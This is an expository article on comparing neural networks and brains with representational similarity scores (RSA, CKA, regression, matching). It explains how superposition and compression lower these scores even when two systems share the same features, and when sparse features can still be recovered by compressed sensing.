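# Comparing neural systems by their underlying features rather than their raw activations

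## What it means to compare two neural systems

Representational alignment is the degree to which two neural systems respond alike to the same inputs. Each system may be an artificial network or a brain. Researchers show both the same images or sentences, record the activity inside each, and reduce the two recordings to one number, an alignment score. (The name has nothing to do with aligning AI with human aims.)

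Neuroscientists use these scores to judge how well an artificial network models a brain area. Much of the optimism about such models goes back to a finding, recounted by Khosla and Williams (2023) in *Soft Matching Distance*, that networks trained to categorise objects develop internal responses similar to those of the macaque inferotemporal cortex, an area neuroscientists link to object recognition. Machine-learning researchers compare networks with each other. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) asked whether one architecture learns similar representations when training starts from different random weights, and which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another. Outputs alone would not answer either question because, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*,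 two networks can give the same answers through dissimilar internal activity.

### Recordings without a common index

Suppose a researcher shows $N$ inputs to a system with $p$ neurons and records the neurons' responses, called activations, in a table $X$ with $N$ rows and $p$ columns. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is neuron $j$'s response to input $i$. In brain scans, a column usually represents a voxel, a small block of tissue, rather than a single cell. Showing the same inputs to a second system gives a table $Y$ with $N$ rows and $q$ columns. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes a comparison in general as two systems, a set of measurements from each, and a function that turns the two sets into a score.

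The rows of the two tables correspond because both systems received the same inputs, but the columns don't. Nobody knows which unit of a network corresponds to which voxel, if any does, and the numbering of neurons is arbitrary even in two networks of identical design. So a score can't just subtract one table from the other. It has to ignore some differences, and scores differ mainly in which ones they ignore.

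The technical word here is invariance: a score is invariant to a change if making that change in a system leaves the score where it was. Klabunde and colleagues list six kinds of change:

- reordering the neurons;
- rotating or reflecting the activation space (the space with one axis per neuron, in which each input is a point);
- multiplying every activation by one positive number;
- shifting every response by the same vector;
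- applying any invertible linear map, which may stretch some directions more than others;
- applying such a map and a shift together.

Reordering is a special case of rotating and reflecting, and both are special cases of an invertible linear map. The more changes a score ignores, the more pairs of systems it rates as identical.

### Four scores

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets around the missing correspondence by comparing inputs with inputs. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini set it out in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), with the mismatch between model units and brain measurements as their starting problem. For each system, the researcher fills a square table with the similarity of every pair of inputs, and then correlates the two tables:

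$$M^X_{ij}=\langle x_i,x_j\rangle,\qquad \mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\big(M^X_{ij},\,M^Y_{ij}\big)\ \text{over all pairs } i<j$$

Here $x_i$ is row $i$ of $X$, the angle brackets denote the inner product, and corr is the Pearson correlation. If both systems respond alike to a cat and a dog but differently to a cat and a car, the tables agree on those pairs and the score goes up. In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used 96 stimuli, half of them animate, and built a 96-by-96 table for each model and each brain region. Each entry was a dissimilarity, calculated as 1 minus the correlation between two response patterns.

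The choice of similarity function affects which differences representational similarity analysis (RSA) ignores. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) uses inner products, which stay the same when the activation space rotates. A correlation between two response patterns can change, because it first subtracts each pattern's average over neurons, and a rotation can alter that average. Klabunde and colleagues therefore list RSA's invariances as dependent on the similarity function, although people often describe RSA simply as rotation-invariant.

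Linear centered kernel alignment (linear CKA) is the score that Kornblith and colleagues proposed. The researcher first centres the columns, which means subtracting from each neuron its average over the inputs, and then computes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator takes the inner product of every neuron in $X$ with every neuron in $Y$, squares each and adds them up. It looks like a comparison of neurons, but a line of algebra gives the same number by multiplying the two input-by-input similarity tables entry by entry and summing. Linear CKA is thus close kin to RSA, with centred columns and with each input's similarity to itself included. It runs from 0 to 1, and no rotation, shift or common rescaling moves it. Uneven stretching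 does. Kornblith and colleagues wanted it that way, partly because they proved that a score invariant to every invertible linear map gives the same value to all systems with as many linearly independent neurons as there are inputs.

The regression score measures how well a linear map predicts one system's activations from the other's:

$$R^2(Y\to X)=1-\frac{\min_B\lVert X-YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

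$B$ is a matrix of weights, and with centred columns $R^2$ is the share of the variance in $X$ that the best weights account for. The score depends on which system predicts the other. It stays the same under any invertible linear map of the predicting system $Y$, since $B$ can undo the map, but for the predicted system $X$ it stays the same only under rotation, a shift and a common rescaling. If $Y$ has as many independent neurons as there are inputs, the fit is perfect whatever $X$ contains, so researchers penalise large weights and test on inputs held out of the fit. When Khosla and Williams predicted brain scans from image networks, they used 70% of their images for fitting, 10% for choosing the penalty and 20% for testing, and reported the correlation between predicted and measured responses.

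Matching scores pair up individual neurons. Write $\rho_{ij}$ for the correlation, over all inputs, between neuron $i$ of $X$ and neuron $j$ of $Y$. When both systems have $p$ neurons, one-to-one matching looks for the pairing $\pi$ with the highest average correlation:

$$s_{\text{one-to-one}}=\frac1p\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_{i,\pi(i)}$$

The number of possible pairings, $p!$, rules out trying them all, but standard algorithms find the best one efficiently. For systems of different size there is semi-matching, which lets each neuron in $X$ take its best partner in $Y$, even if another neuron has already taken it:

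$$s_{\text{semi}}=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\max_{j}\rho_{ij}$$

This favours big systems. Khosla and Williams give the case of two three-neuron networks with nothing in common and a six-neuron network that contains a perfect partner for every neuron in both. Semi-matching gives each small network a score of 1 with the large one, and the two small networks a score of 0 with each other. Their remedy, soft matching, spreads each neuron's weight over several partners:

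$$s_{\text{soft}}=\max_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\rho_{ij},\qquad P_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j P_{ij}=\tfrac1p,\quad \sum_i P_{ij}=\tfrac1q$$

Soft matching can be pictured as shipping goods. Each of the $p$ neurons in $X$ is a warehouse with $1/p$ of the stock, each of the $q$ neurons in $Y$ must receive $1/q$, and $P$ is the shipping plan. Every neuron in both networks must be matched, so half of the large network's neurons get poor matches and its score with either small one drops to 0.5. When both networks have the same number of neurons, soft matching reduces to one-to-one matching.

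| Score | What leaves it unmoved | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (inner products) | reordering, rotation, common rescaling | shifts, uneven stretching |
| Linear CKA | reordering, rotation, common rescaling, shifts | uneven stretching |
| Regression | any invertible linear map of the predicting system; rotation, shift or common rescaling of the predicted one | uneven stretching of the predicted system |
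| Matching (soft or one-to-one) | reordering, shifts, positive rescaling of any neuron | rotation |

Matching, unlike the other measures, is sensitive to rotation. Khosla and Williams randomly rotated the 64 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. Many of these filters detect edges at particular angles, but after the rotation the individual units showed almost no trace of the edge detectors. Linear CKA treats the original and rotated versions as equivalent, while soft matching distinguishes them.

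### Features that share neurons

All four scores start from activations. Many researchers think that the more natural parts of a representation are features: underlying variables such as the presence of a wheel, or whether a text is in French. Let the vector $z$ hold the values of $n$ features on some input and let $y$ hold the activations of $m$ neurons. The simplest model of how the features produce the activations is linear:

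$$y=Az$$

The matrix $A$ is the system's arrangement of features. Column $j$ is the direction in activation space that the system assigns to feature $j$, and row $i$ is the mixture of features that neuron $i$ responds to. Liu and colleagues say a representation is in superposition when it has fewer neurons than features ($m<n$). The feature directions then can't all be at right angles, so features interfere, which means a reading along one feature's direction also picks up some of the others.

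Superposition is one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, give the example of a visual neuron that fires for parts of cats and parts of cars. But a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that if two features each have their own neuron and the activation space rotates by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, yet the features' directions are still at right angles and the features don't interfere. Shi and colleagues also use a stricter definition of superposition, which requires that the directions overlap and that some decoder can recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

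When a system has fewer neurons than features, reading the features back depends on their being sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, one neuron with activation $z_1-z_2$, where each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. A positive activation means the first feature is on, and a negative one means the second is. Mistakes happen only when both are on and cancel. This rule explains a share $1-p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, about 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01, while the best linear reading explains half, however rare the features are. So a system can hold features that a linear readout will miss but a nonlinear one can recover.

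### Sparse autoencoders

In a trained network or a brain, nobody knows $z$ or $A$ to begin with. The usual tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units. The variety that Longon and colleagues use, called TopK, works in two steps:

$$s=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,y+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{dec}}\,s+b_{\text{dec}}$$

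The encoder turns the $m$ activations in $y$ into a longer list of $F$ numbers. TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder builds an estimate $\hat y$ of the original activations from what remains. The entries of $s$ are the SAE's latents. Training adjusts both weight matrices and both offsets to minimise, over a batch of $B$ inputs,

$$\mathcal L=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert y_i-\hat y_i\rVert^2+\alpha\,\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert e_i-\hat e_i\rVert^2$$

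The first term is the rebuilding error. The second addresses the problem that some latents stop firing early in training and never recover. Here $e_i=y_i-\hat y_i$ is the part of the activations that the SAE failed to rebuild, and $\hat e_i$ is an attempt to rebuild that part from these dead latents alone, which trains them to become useful again. Longon and colleagues set the weight $\alpha$ to 0.1 for toy models and 0.0001 for full-size image networks.

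The decoder has the same form as $y=Az$, apart from the offset, so researchers hope that each latent stands for one feature and that each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ points along that feature's direction, up to order and scale. These columns are the SAE's dictionary. But the SAE is trained only to reconstruct its input accurately from few latents, and there is much dispute over whether the latents that achieve this are the features the network itself uses.

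### Three features in two neurons

A small example shows how the arrangement of features affects similarity scores. Two systems each have two neurons and represent the same three features, with exactly one feature active on any input. The systems differ only in which directions they assign to features 2 and 3.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
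| System B | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |

Both systems receive three inputs, one for each feature. For RSA, the similarities between input pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 are (0, 0.71, 0.71) in system A and (0.71, 0, 0.71) in system B. Subtracting the mean from each list and dividing by a common factor gives (−2, 1, 1) and (1, −2, 1). The products of corresponding entries sum to −3 and the squares in each list sum to 6, so the correlation is −3/6, or −0.5.

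The two systems get a worse score than unrelated systems would, even though each feature produces its own pattern of activity in both, and anyone who knows the three directions can identify the active feature without error. An ideal SAE with three latents, one active at a time, would give identical latents for the two systems, up to their order.

The value is negative partly because the set of inputs is so small. The table below adds the other scores and a second, larger set of inputs. In the second set, one feature is still active at a time, but its strength varies evenly around zero.

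| Score | Three inputs, one per feature | Many inputs, strengths vary around zero |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| Linear CKA | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Regression, A to B | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| One-to-one matching | 0.45 | 0.80 |

As described earlier, the regression score of 1.00 is not evidence that the systems are alike, because with centred columns a linear map can carry any three points that don't lie on a line to any other three. Once strengths vary, no linear map fits perfectly. In system A, the third direction is 0.71 times the sum of the other two. A linear map would have to preserve that relation, but it doesn't hold in system B. The numbers in this toy example shouldn't be taken as typical, but they show that two systems with identical features can score below 1, as they do on every measure with the larger set. Liu and colleagues derive how RSA, linear CKA and regression depend on the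 arrangements in general.

Whether that shortfall is a mistake depends on what the score was for. Liu and colleagues describe the standard scores as measures of linear similarity between activations, which mix what a system represents with how it encodes it, but they don't call the scores flawed. Longon and colleagues think the superposition has to be removed first, insofar as one wants to know how many features two systems share. Someone with other purposes could reply that the arrangement is part of the representation. In system A, a linear readout can tell feature 1 from feature 2 without interference, in system B it can do so for features 1 and 3, and any downstream component receives activations rather than a list of features.

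Khosla and Williams describe a related dispute, "tuning matters" against "geometry is all you need", over whether it matters what individual neurons respond to or only what shape the responses make together. These aren't fixed camps, since Khosla is an author of all three papers and Williams of two. The question that divides researchers is whether an alignment score should measure only what two systems represent, or also how they store it.

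## The case for comparing features: how compressed codes lower the scores

Scores computed from activations can mislead anyone who only wants to know which features two systems share. Longon and colleagues argued this for matching scores in October 2025, and Liu and colleagues argued it for RSA, linear CKA and regression in March 2026. Their argument is roughly that the scores depend on how each system arranges its features, so two systems with exactly the same features can score close to zero. If the features are sparse enough, a suitable decoder can still recover them from the activations, so a low score doesn't mean that either system has lost any of them. The scores also drop more for some systems than for others, so they can rank pairs of systems in the wrong order.

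### RSA and linear CKA compare overlaps between features

Suppose systems $a$ and $b$ represent the same $n$ features. On any input, their activations are $y_a=A_az$ and $y_b=A_bz$, where the vector $z$ of feature values is the same for both. Assume that the inputs are independent draws and that the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1, so $\mathbb E[zz^\top]=I$.

RSA starts from the similarity between inputs $i$ and $j$, which in system $a$ is

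$$M^a_{ij}=(A_az_i)^\top(A_az_j)=z_i^\top G_a z_j,\qquad G_a=A_a^\top A_a$$

$G_a$ is the Gram matrix of the arrangement, a table with one row and one column per feature. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the features' directions. Its off-diagonal entries are the inner products between the directions of different features, which measure how strongly each pair of features interferes.

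RSA correlates $M^a_{ij}$ with $M^b_{ij}$ over all pairs of different inputs. Both average zero, because the features do, so their covariance is just the average of their product:

$$\mathbb E\big[M^a_{ij}M^b_{ij}\big]=\mathbb E\big[z_i^\top G_a\,z_jz_j^\top\,G_b\,z_i\big]=\mathbb E\big[z_i^\top G_aG_b\,z_i\big]=\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)$$

Averaging over $z_j$ turns $z_jz_j^\top$ into the identity, and averaging over $z_i$ leaves the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Putting $a$ in place of $b$ gives the variance, $\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)$. With many inputs, then,

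$$\mathrm{RSA}\;\to\;\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}}$$

Linear CKA gives the same result. If the rows of a table $Z$ hold the feature values of $N$ inputs, the activation tables are $X=ZA_a^\top$ and $Y=ZA_b^\top$. For large $N$, $Z^\top Z$ is close to $N$ times the identity, so $Y^\top X$ is close to $NA_bA_a^\top$. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared entries of $Y^\top X$, which is then about $N^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)$. The two factors in the denominator are about $N\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)}$ and $N\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}$, so $N$ cancels.

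$\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)$ is the sum of the entrywise products of the two Gram matrices, so the formula is the cosine of the angle between them, with each matrix treated as a single vector. The formula no longer contains the feature values $z$.

The three-feature example from the previous section provides a check. All its directions have length 1, so both Gram matrices have ones on the diagonal. The overlaps for feature pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 are (0, 0.71, 0.71) in system A and (0.71, 0, 0.71) in system B. Only one pair overlaps in both systems, so the numerator is 3 from the diagonals plus 2 × 0.5 from that pair, or 4. Each trace in the denominator is 3 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 5. The result is 4/5, which matches the 0.80 that both scores gave for the larger set of inputs.

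If a system represents all its features at right angles and with equal lengths, its Gram matrix is a multiple of the identity. Two such systems score 1 however their activation spaces are rotated. A system with fewer neurons than features can't put them all at right angles. When $n$ directions of length 1 share $m$ dimensions, the squared entries of $G$ must add up to at least $n^2/m$, and everything beyond the $n$ ones on the diagonal is interference. If the interference in one system is unrelated to the interference in the other, the off-diagonal products roughly cancel and the numerator stays near $n$. The score then can't rise much above $n/(n^2/m)=m/n$, however well each system packs its features. It can be higher only if the two patterns of interference are similar, and two systems with the same Gram matrix score 1 at any level of compression. Liu and colleagues accept that their argument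 requires different systems to have different arrangements.

### What unrelated arrangements score

The obvious benchmark is a pair of unrelated arrangements, where both systems have $m$ neurons and every entry of $A_a$ and $A_b$ is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution.

A diagonal entry of $G_a$ is then a sum of $m$ squared normal variables. It averages $m$, and its square averages $m^2+2m$. An off-diagonal entry averages 0, and its square averages $m$. There are $n$ diagonal entries and $n(n-1)$ others, so

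$$\mathbb E\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)=n(m^2+2m)+n(n-1)m=nm(m+n+1)$$

In the product of the two systems' matrices the off-diagonal terms average out, and the diagonal ones give $\mathbb E\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)=nm^2$. Dividing the averages, which is accurate enough for large systems, gives

$$\mathrm{RSA}\approx\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

Two systems that encode the same 1,000 features in 100 neurons each have a score of 100/1101, or about 0.09. Two random directions in 100 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine of around 0.1, positive or negative, so no single pair of features interferes much. But $G_a$ has 999,000 off-diagonal entries, which together contribute about 99.9 million to $\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)$, compared with 10.2 million from the diagonal, and on average none of this interference matches the other system's.

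Liu and colleagues ran this benchmark as a simulation. They drew 1,000 feature values between 0 and 1 for each of 16,384 inputs and set all but the $k$ largest to zero, with $k$ ranging from 2 to 64. The derivation requires features that average zero, which these don't, but the difference is small when so few are active. For each network size, they averaged over 200 pairs of random arrangements. RSA, linear CKA and regression scores all fell as the number of neurons decreased. With eight active features, they tested networks of about 8 to 193 neurons, for which the formula predicts RSA and CKA scores from 0.008 to 0.16. The formula assumes that all features have the same variance, and the drop is smaller if a few features carry most of the variance.

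Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) found much the same effect without discussing features. In *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, they studied recordings from only some of a brain area's neurons. They modelled the recording as a random Gaussian projection of the full population, which is mathematically close to the compression of features into neurons. CKA computed from the recorded neurons is systematically too low, and the error grows as the number of neurons shrinks. They attribute this to the structure of each system's table of similarities between inputs, which has a few strong patterns and many weak ones. With few neurons, the weak patterns blur into each other. They confirmed the prediction on activations from ResNet18, an image-recognition network.

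This makes the mechanism more credible, but it also means that low scores between networks and brains could instead result from recording too few neurons. Kang and colleagues correct for the small sample by estimating the score for the whole population, without extracting features.

### Regression and the missing dimensions

Regression is free to stretch and remix the predicting system's activations, but it can't undo compression. With uncorrelated features of equal variance and many inputs, the best weights for predicting $y_b$ from $y_a$ are

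$$W=A_bA_a^\top(A_aA_a^\top)^{-1}$$

and the prediction error on an input is $y_b-Wy_a=(A_b-WA_a)z$. The share of variance explained is therefore

$$R^2(a\to b)=1-\frac{\lVert A_b-WA_a\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A_b\rVert_F^2}$$

The matrix $WA_a$ equals $A_bP_a$, where $P_a=A_a^\top(A_aA_a^\top)^{-1}A_a$. This $P_a$ is a projection. It takes a point in the $n$-dimensional space of features and keeps only the part that lies in the subspace spanned by the rows of $A_a$, which has $m_a$ dimensions if system $a$ has $m_a$ linearly independent neurons. Because the kept and discarded parts are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem simplifies the score to

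$$R^2(a\to b)=\frac{\lVert A_bP_a\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A_b\rVert_F^2}=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_bP_a)}{\mathrm{Tr}(G_b)}$$

Each neuron of system $b$ responds to a mixture of features, which is a vector in feature space. System $a$ can reproduce only the part of that vector that lies in its own $m_a$-dimensional subspace. If the arrangements are independent and Gaussian, the mixtures in $b$ are equally likely to point in any direction, and the expected share inside the subspace is $m_a/n$. With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, that is 0.10, almost the same as the other two scores.

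The share of variance explained does not depend on the size of the predicted system, so regression between systems of unequal size gives different scores in each direction. If both hold the same 1,000 features, a system with 450 neurons explains 45% of the variance in one with 150, but the smaller system explains only 15% of the variance in the larger. A reader could easily mistake this for evidence that the larger system has features the smaller one lacks.

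The same formula shows why extracting features from only the predicting system is enough. If the predictors are the features, $P_a$ is the identity and $R^2$ is 1, because the linear map can mix the features into whatever arrangement the target uses. Longon and colleagues point this out because they think recordings of brain activity contain too little data to train a reliable SAE.

### Matching scores

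Matching scores pair individual neurons, so for them the rows of $A$ matter directly. Rescale each row to length 1. With uncorrelated features of equal variance, the correlation between neuron $i$ of system $a$ and neuron $j$ of system $b$ is then the inner product of their two rows. Longon and colleagues conclude that the matching score reaches 1 only if the two systems' neurons have the same mixtures, up to order. (They also allow for flipped signs, which works if the score ignores the sign of a correlation.)

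Their first example pairs a system whose neurons hold one feature each with a system whose neurons mix $q$ features in equal parts. For a mixed neuron's row to have length 1, each of its $q$ weights must be $1/\sqrt q$. Its best partner in the other system is a neuron that holds one of those features, and the inner product of the two rows is that single weight:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{\sqrt q}$$

Mixing three features lowers the score to 0.58, and mixing ten lowers it to 0.32.

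Matching scores can also fall without superposition. When the 45-degree rotation described earlier spreads two features over two neurons, the matching score with the unrotated system is $1/\sqrt2$, about 0.71, although the features don't interfere. RSA, CKA and regression all give 1 for this pair. A matching score below 1 means that the neurons carry different mixtures of features, which can happen whether or not features outnumber neurons.

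The other example in the paper does have more features than neurons. Both systems put features in pairs, but one shifts the pairing by a step. Here it is for six features, with the last pair wrapped around:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System a | features 1 and 2 | features 3 and 4 | features 5 and 6 |
| System b | features 2 and 3 | features 4 and 5 | features 6 and 1 |

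Any neuron in $a$ shares at most one feature with any neuron in $b$, so with equal weights the highest possible correlation is $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}=0.5$, which is also the matching score. The formulas above also happen to give 0.5 for RSA, CKA and regression.

This example shows clearly how a score falls, but it is a poor example of hidden agreement because the two systems preserve different distinctions. In system $a$, features 1 and 2 have the same direction, so when neuron 1 fires, no decoder can determine which of them caused it. System $b$ separates those two but does not separate 2 from 3. A score of 0.5 therefore seems fair. Giving the features in each pair opposite signs would help a decoder distinguish them, as in Shi and colleagues' one-neuron case, provided the features are never negative and the two rarely fire together. Otherwise, each feature has to spread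 over several neurons in its own pattern.

Random Gaussian arrangements do spread them that way. The rows of two unrelated arrangements of 1,000 features have inner products of around 0.03, positive or negative. Even if each of 100 neurons could take its best partner among the 100 in the other arrangement, the average inner product would only be about 0.08.

### Recovering features from few neurons

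In the running example, every score is 0.1 or lower even though the two systems have identical features. These scores could still be right, because 100 neurons may be unable to carry 1,000 features, and each system may have lost a different majority of them. This is true for linear readouts, since the best linear decoder recovers only $m/n$ of the features' variance, or 10%. The case for comparing features therefore depends on a nonlinear decoder that recovers much more.

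Compressed sensing is the theory of when such a decoder exists. It was developed in signal processing to reconstruct a signal, such as a medical scan, from fewer measurements than the signal has entries. Here, the measurements correspond to neurons and the entries to features. Sparsity makes the reconstruction possible. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, start from an exact condition: activations $y=Az$ uniquely identify every $z$ with at most $k$ active features, among all such vectors, if and only if every set of $2k$ columns of $A$ is linearly independent. If two different vectors with at most $k$ active features produced the same activations, their difference would have at most $2k$ non-zero entries, and $A$ would map it to zero.

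So at least $2k$ neurons are necessary, and $2k$ are enough for a suitable $A$. With eight active features, that is 16 neurons, regardless of the total number of features. But a decoder that relies on this guarantee alone has to search through the possible sets of active features, and there are about $2.4\times10^{19}$ ways to choose 8 from 1,000. It also has no protection against noise.

The practical alternative is $\ell_1$ minimisation. Among all the feature vectors that would produce the observed activations, it picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum:

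$$\min_{z}\sum_{j}|z_j|\quad\text{such that}\quad Az=y$$

Computers can solve this efficiently, and the solutions tend to be sparse. Chou and colleagues give the exact condition here as well, called the null space property. It requires that, for every non-zero vector that $A$ sends to zero, the $k$ largest absolute values of its entries add up to less than the remaining absolute values combined.

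Checking that condition directly is hard, so guarantees often go through a stronger one, the restricted isometry property (RIP). A matrix $A$ has it at order $s$, with constant $\delta$ between 0 and 1, if for every vector $v$ with at most $s$ non-zero entries

$$(1-\delta)\lVert v\rVert^2\;\le\;\lVert Av\rVert^2\;\le\;(1+\delta)\lVert v\rVert^2$$

In words, $A$ nearly preserves the length of sparse vectors, though it can't do so for all vectors. If this holds at order $2k$ with $\delta$ below $1/\sqrt2$ (about 0.71), then $\ell_1$ minimisation recovers every vector with $k$ active features. In a version that tolerates noise, the error grows at most in proportion to the noise and the non-sparse part of the vector.

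The RIP depends on the Gram matrix because $\lVert Av\rVert^2=v^\top Gv$, which involves only the entries of $G$ that link features active in $v$. *Extreme principal minors of Wishart and deformed GOE matrices* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the RIP as a condition on all the small blocks of the Gram matrix at once. With eight features active, these blocks are 16 by 16, because a decoder has to tell any set of eight features from any other. An alignment score instead adds up every entry in the matrix, a million of them in the running example. The best reason to think that features can be recoverable despite a low score is that interference can be mild within every 16 by 16 block and still dominate the sum over the whole matrix.

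Longon and colleagues use the RIP to complete their argument. If both arrangements satisfy it and an exact recovery method is available, the features recovered from $a$ and from $b$ are the same up to order and sign, and the matching score between them is 1. (They state the condition at order $k$, with $\delta$ below $\sqrt2-1$. The theorem in Chou and colleagues' introduction puts it at order $2k$.)

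### How many neurons are enough

For random Gaussian arrangements, a number of neurons proportional to $k\ln(n/k)$ is enough, a rate that *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) derives from the geometry of sparse vectors. Liu and colleagues use $k\ln(n/k)$ itself as the threshold but warn that the true threshold may differ by a constant factor. In the running example, with eight active features, their threshold is 8 × ln 125, or about 39 neurons, so 100 neurons appear to be well above it.

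They aren't comfortable enough for the RIP. Dong and colleagues give a formula for how much a Gaussian arrangement stretches its worst block of $s$ features. Relative to the average, the factor $\lambda$ is the solution above 1 of

$$\lambda-\ln\lambda-1=\frac{2s\ln n}{m}$$

For $s=16$, $n=1000$ and $m=100$, $\lambda$ is about 4.8, while the guarantee requires it to be at most 1.71. The formula is exact only in the limit of very many features and a fixed block size, but the gap is so wide that the theorem Longon and colleagues rely on almost certainly doesn't cover this example.

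Fortunately for the argument, the RIP asks for more than is necessary. It promises recovery of every sparse vector, including the most awkward of the $10^{19}$ combinations. A weaker and arguably more relevant promise is that recovery works for a given vector with high probability over random arrangements. For that, according to *Compressed Sensing with Prior Information* (2014), it is enough to have

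$$m\ge 2k\ln(n/k)+\tfrac75k+1$$

which here means 90 neurons. The running example passes.

Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013), in *Living on the edge*, located the point where $\ell_1$ minimisation switches from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. Their formula puts this point at no more than about 51 neurons for this example. The margin of error in their proof is wide for a system this small, but in their experiments on vectors with 100 entries, the predicted switch almost perfectly matched the measured 50% success line.

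The next table shows that point for several levels of sparsity, calculated from their formula with 1,000 features in every case. It also shows the scores that two unrelated Gaussian arrangements of that size would get.

| Active features $k$ | $k\ln(n/k)$ | Neurons at the switch to recovery (upper estimate) | RSA or CKA at that size | Regression at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 17 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
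| 8 | 39 | 51 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 32 | 110 | 148 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 176 | 243 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

In this range the switch comes at around 1.35 times $k\ln(n/k)$, so the dividing line that Liu and colleagues use is slightly too low. The sparser the features, the lower the scores can fall before recovery fails. But $k$ doesn't appear in the score formulas, so the scores alone can't show whether the features are recoverable. Two systems with 100 neurons and 1,000 shared features score about 0.09 whether 2 features are active at a time, which makes recovery easy, or 200, which makes it hopeless.

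Two conditions limit how far this carries over to real systems. First, these results all assume that the decoder knows $A$. Somebody studying a trained network has to estimate $A$ and the features together, which is harder. Second, the thresholds are for random matrices, and training is unlikely to produce a Gaussian matrix. Chou and colleagues note that every measurement scheme proven so far to allow recovery from a minimal number of measurements is random, and that optimal guarantees for deterministic schemes remain an open problem. For an actual network, the constant in front of $k\ln(n/k)$ is unknown, and usually so are $n$ and $k$. Compressed sensing makes it plausible that features survive heavy compression, but doesn't guarantee that they do in any particular network.

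### Fewer shared features, higher score

Liu and colleagues argue that compression lowers some scores more than others, so two systems with identical features can score lower than two systems that share only some. This matters because researchers mostly use scores to make comparisons, such as which of several models is closest to a brain area. If compression lowered every score by the same factor, the answer wouldn't change.

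They measure sharing by the overlap

$$u=\frac{l_{ab}}{\sqrt{l_a\,l_b}}$$

where $l_a$ and $l_b$ are the numbers of features in the two systems and $l_{ab}$ is the number they have in common. In their simulation each system had 1,000 features and $u$ ran from 0.7 to 1. They gave system $a$ three times $k\ln(l/k)$ neurons and varied system $b$ between one and three times that unit, with 5% to 20% of a system's features active on each of 8,192 inputs. As the score they used linear CKA. Heavily compressed pairs with full overlap came out below lightly compressed pairs with partial overlap.

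The averages from the Gaussian benchmark show why. Features that only one system holds contribute nothing to $\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)$, so its average is $l_{ab}\,m_am_b$. With $l$ features in each system, the score is about

$$u\,\sqrt{\frac{m_a\,m_b}{(m_a+l+1)(m_b+l+1)}}$$

This formula is an illustrative calculation for independent Gaussian arrangements, not one of Liu and colleagues' theorems. The sizes below correspond to the sparsest setting in their simulation, with 50 active features. The last column applies linear CKA to the features themselves, where the score is $u$.

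| Neurons in $a$ | Neurons in $b$ | Overlap $u$ | CKA on activations | CKA on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 150 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 450 | 450 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

The pair that shares everything gets the lower score. The larger partner would still draw level with only 65% of its features in common.

With 50 of 1,000 features active, as in this example, the formula from Amelunxen and colleagues' paper predicts that $\ell_1$ minimisation starts to recover the features at about 200 neurons, so a decoder based on it would probably fail on the system with 150. Someone could fairly object that this system's features are shared only in theory. But the inversion remains with 210 neurons in $b$, where the fully shared pair scores 0.23, still below 0.25. The score formula also ignores sparsity, so the numbers in the table hold for eight active features too, and 150 neurons are more than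 enough to recover those.

A more important limit is that the inversion occurs only when the candidates differ in compression. For fixed $m_a$ and $m_b$, the formula is proportional to $u$, so the scores rank candidates correctly if they all have the same size and number of features and their arrangements are equally unrelated to the target's. The ranking can mislead when we compare small models with large ones, or models that pack different numbers of features into the same space.

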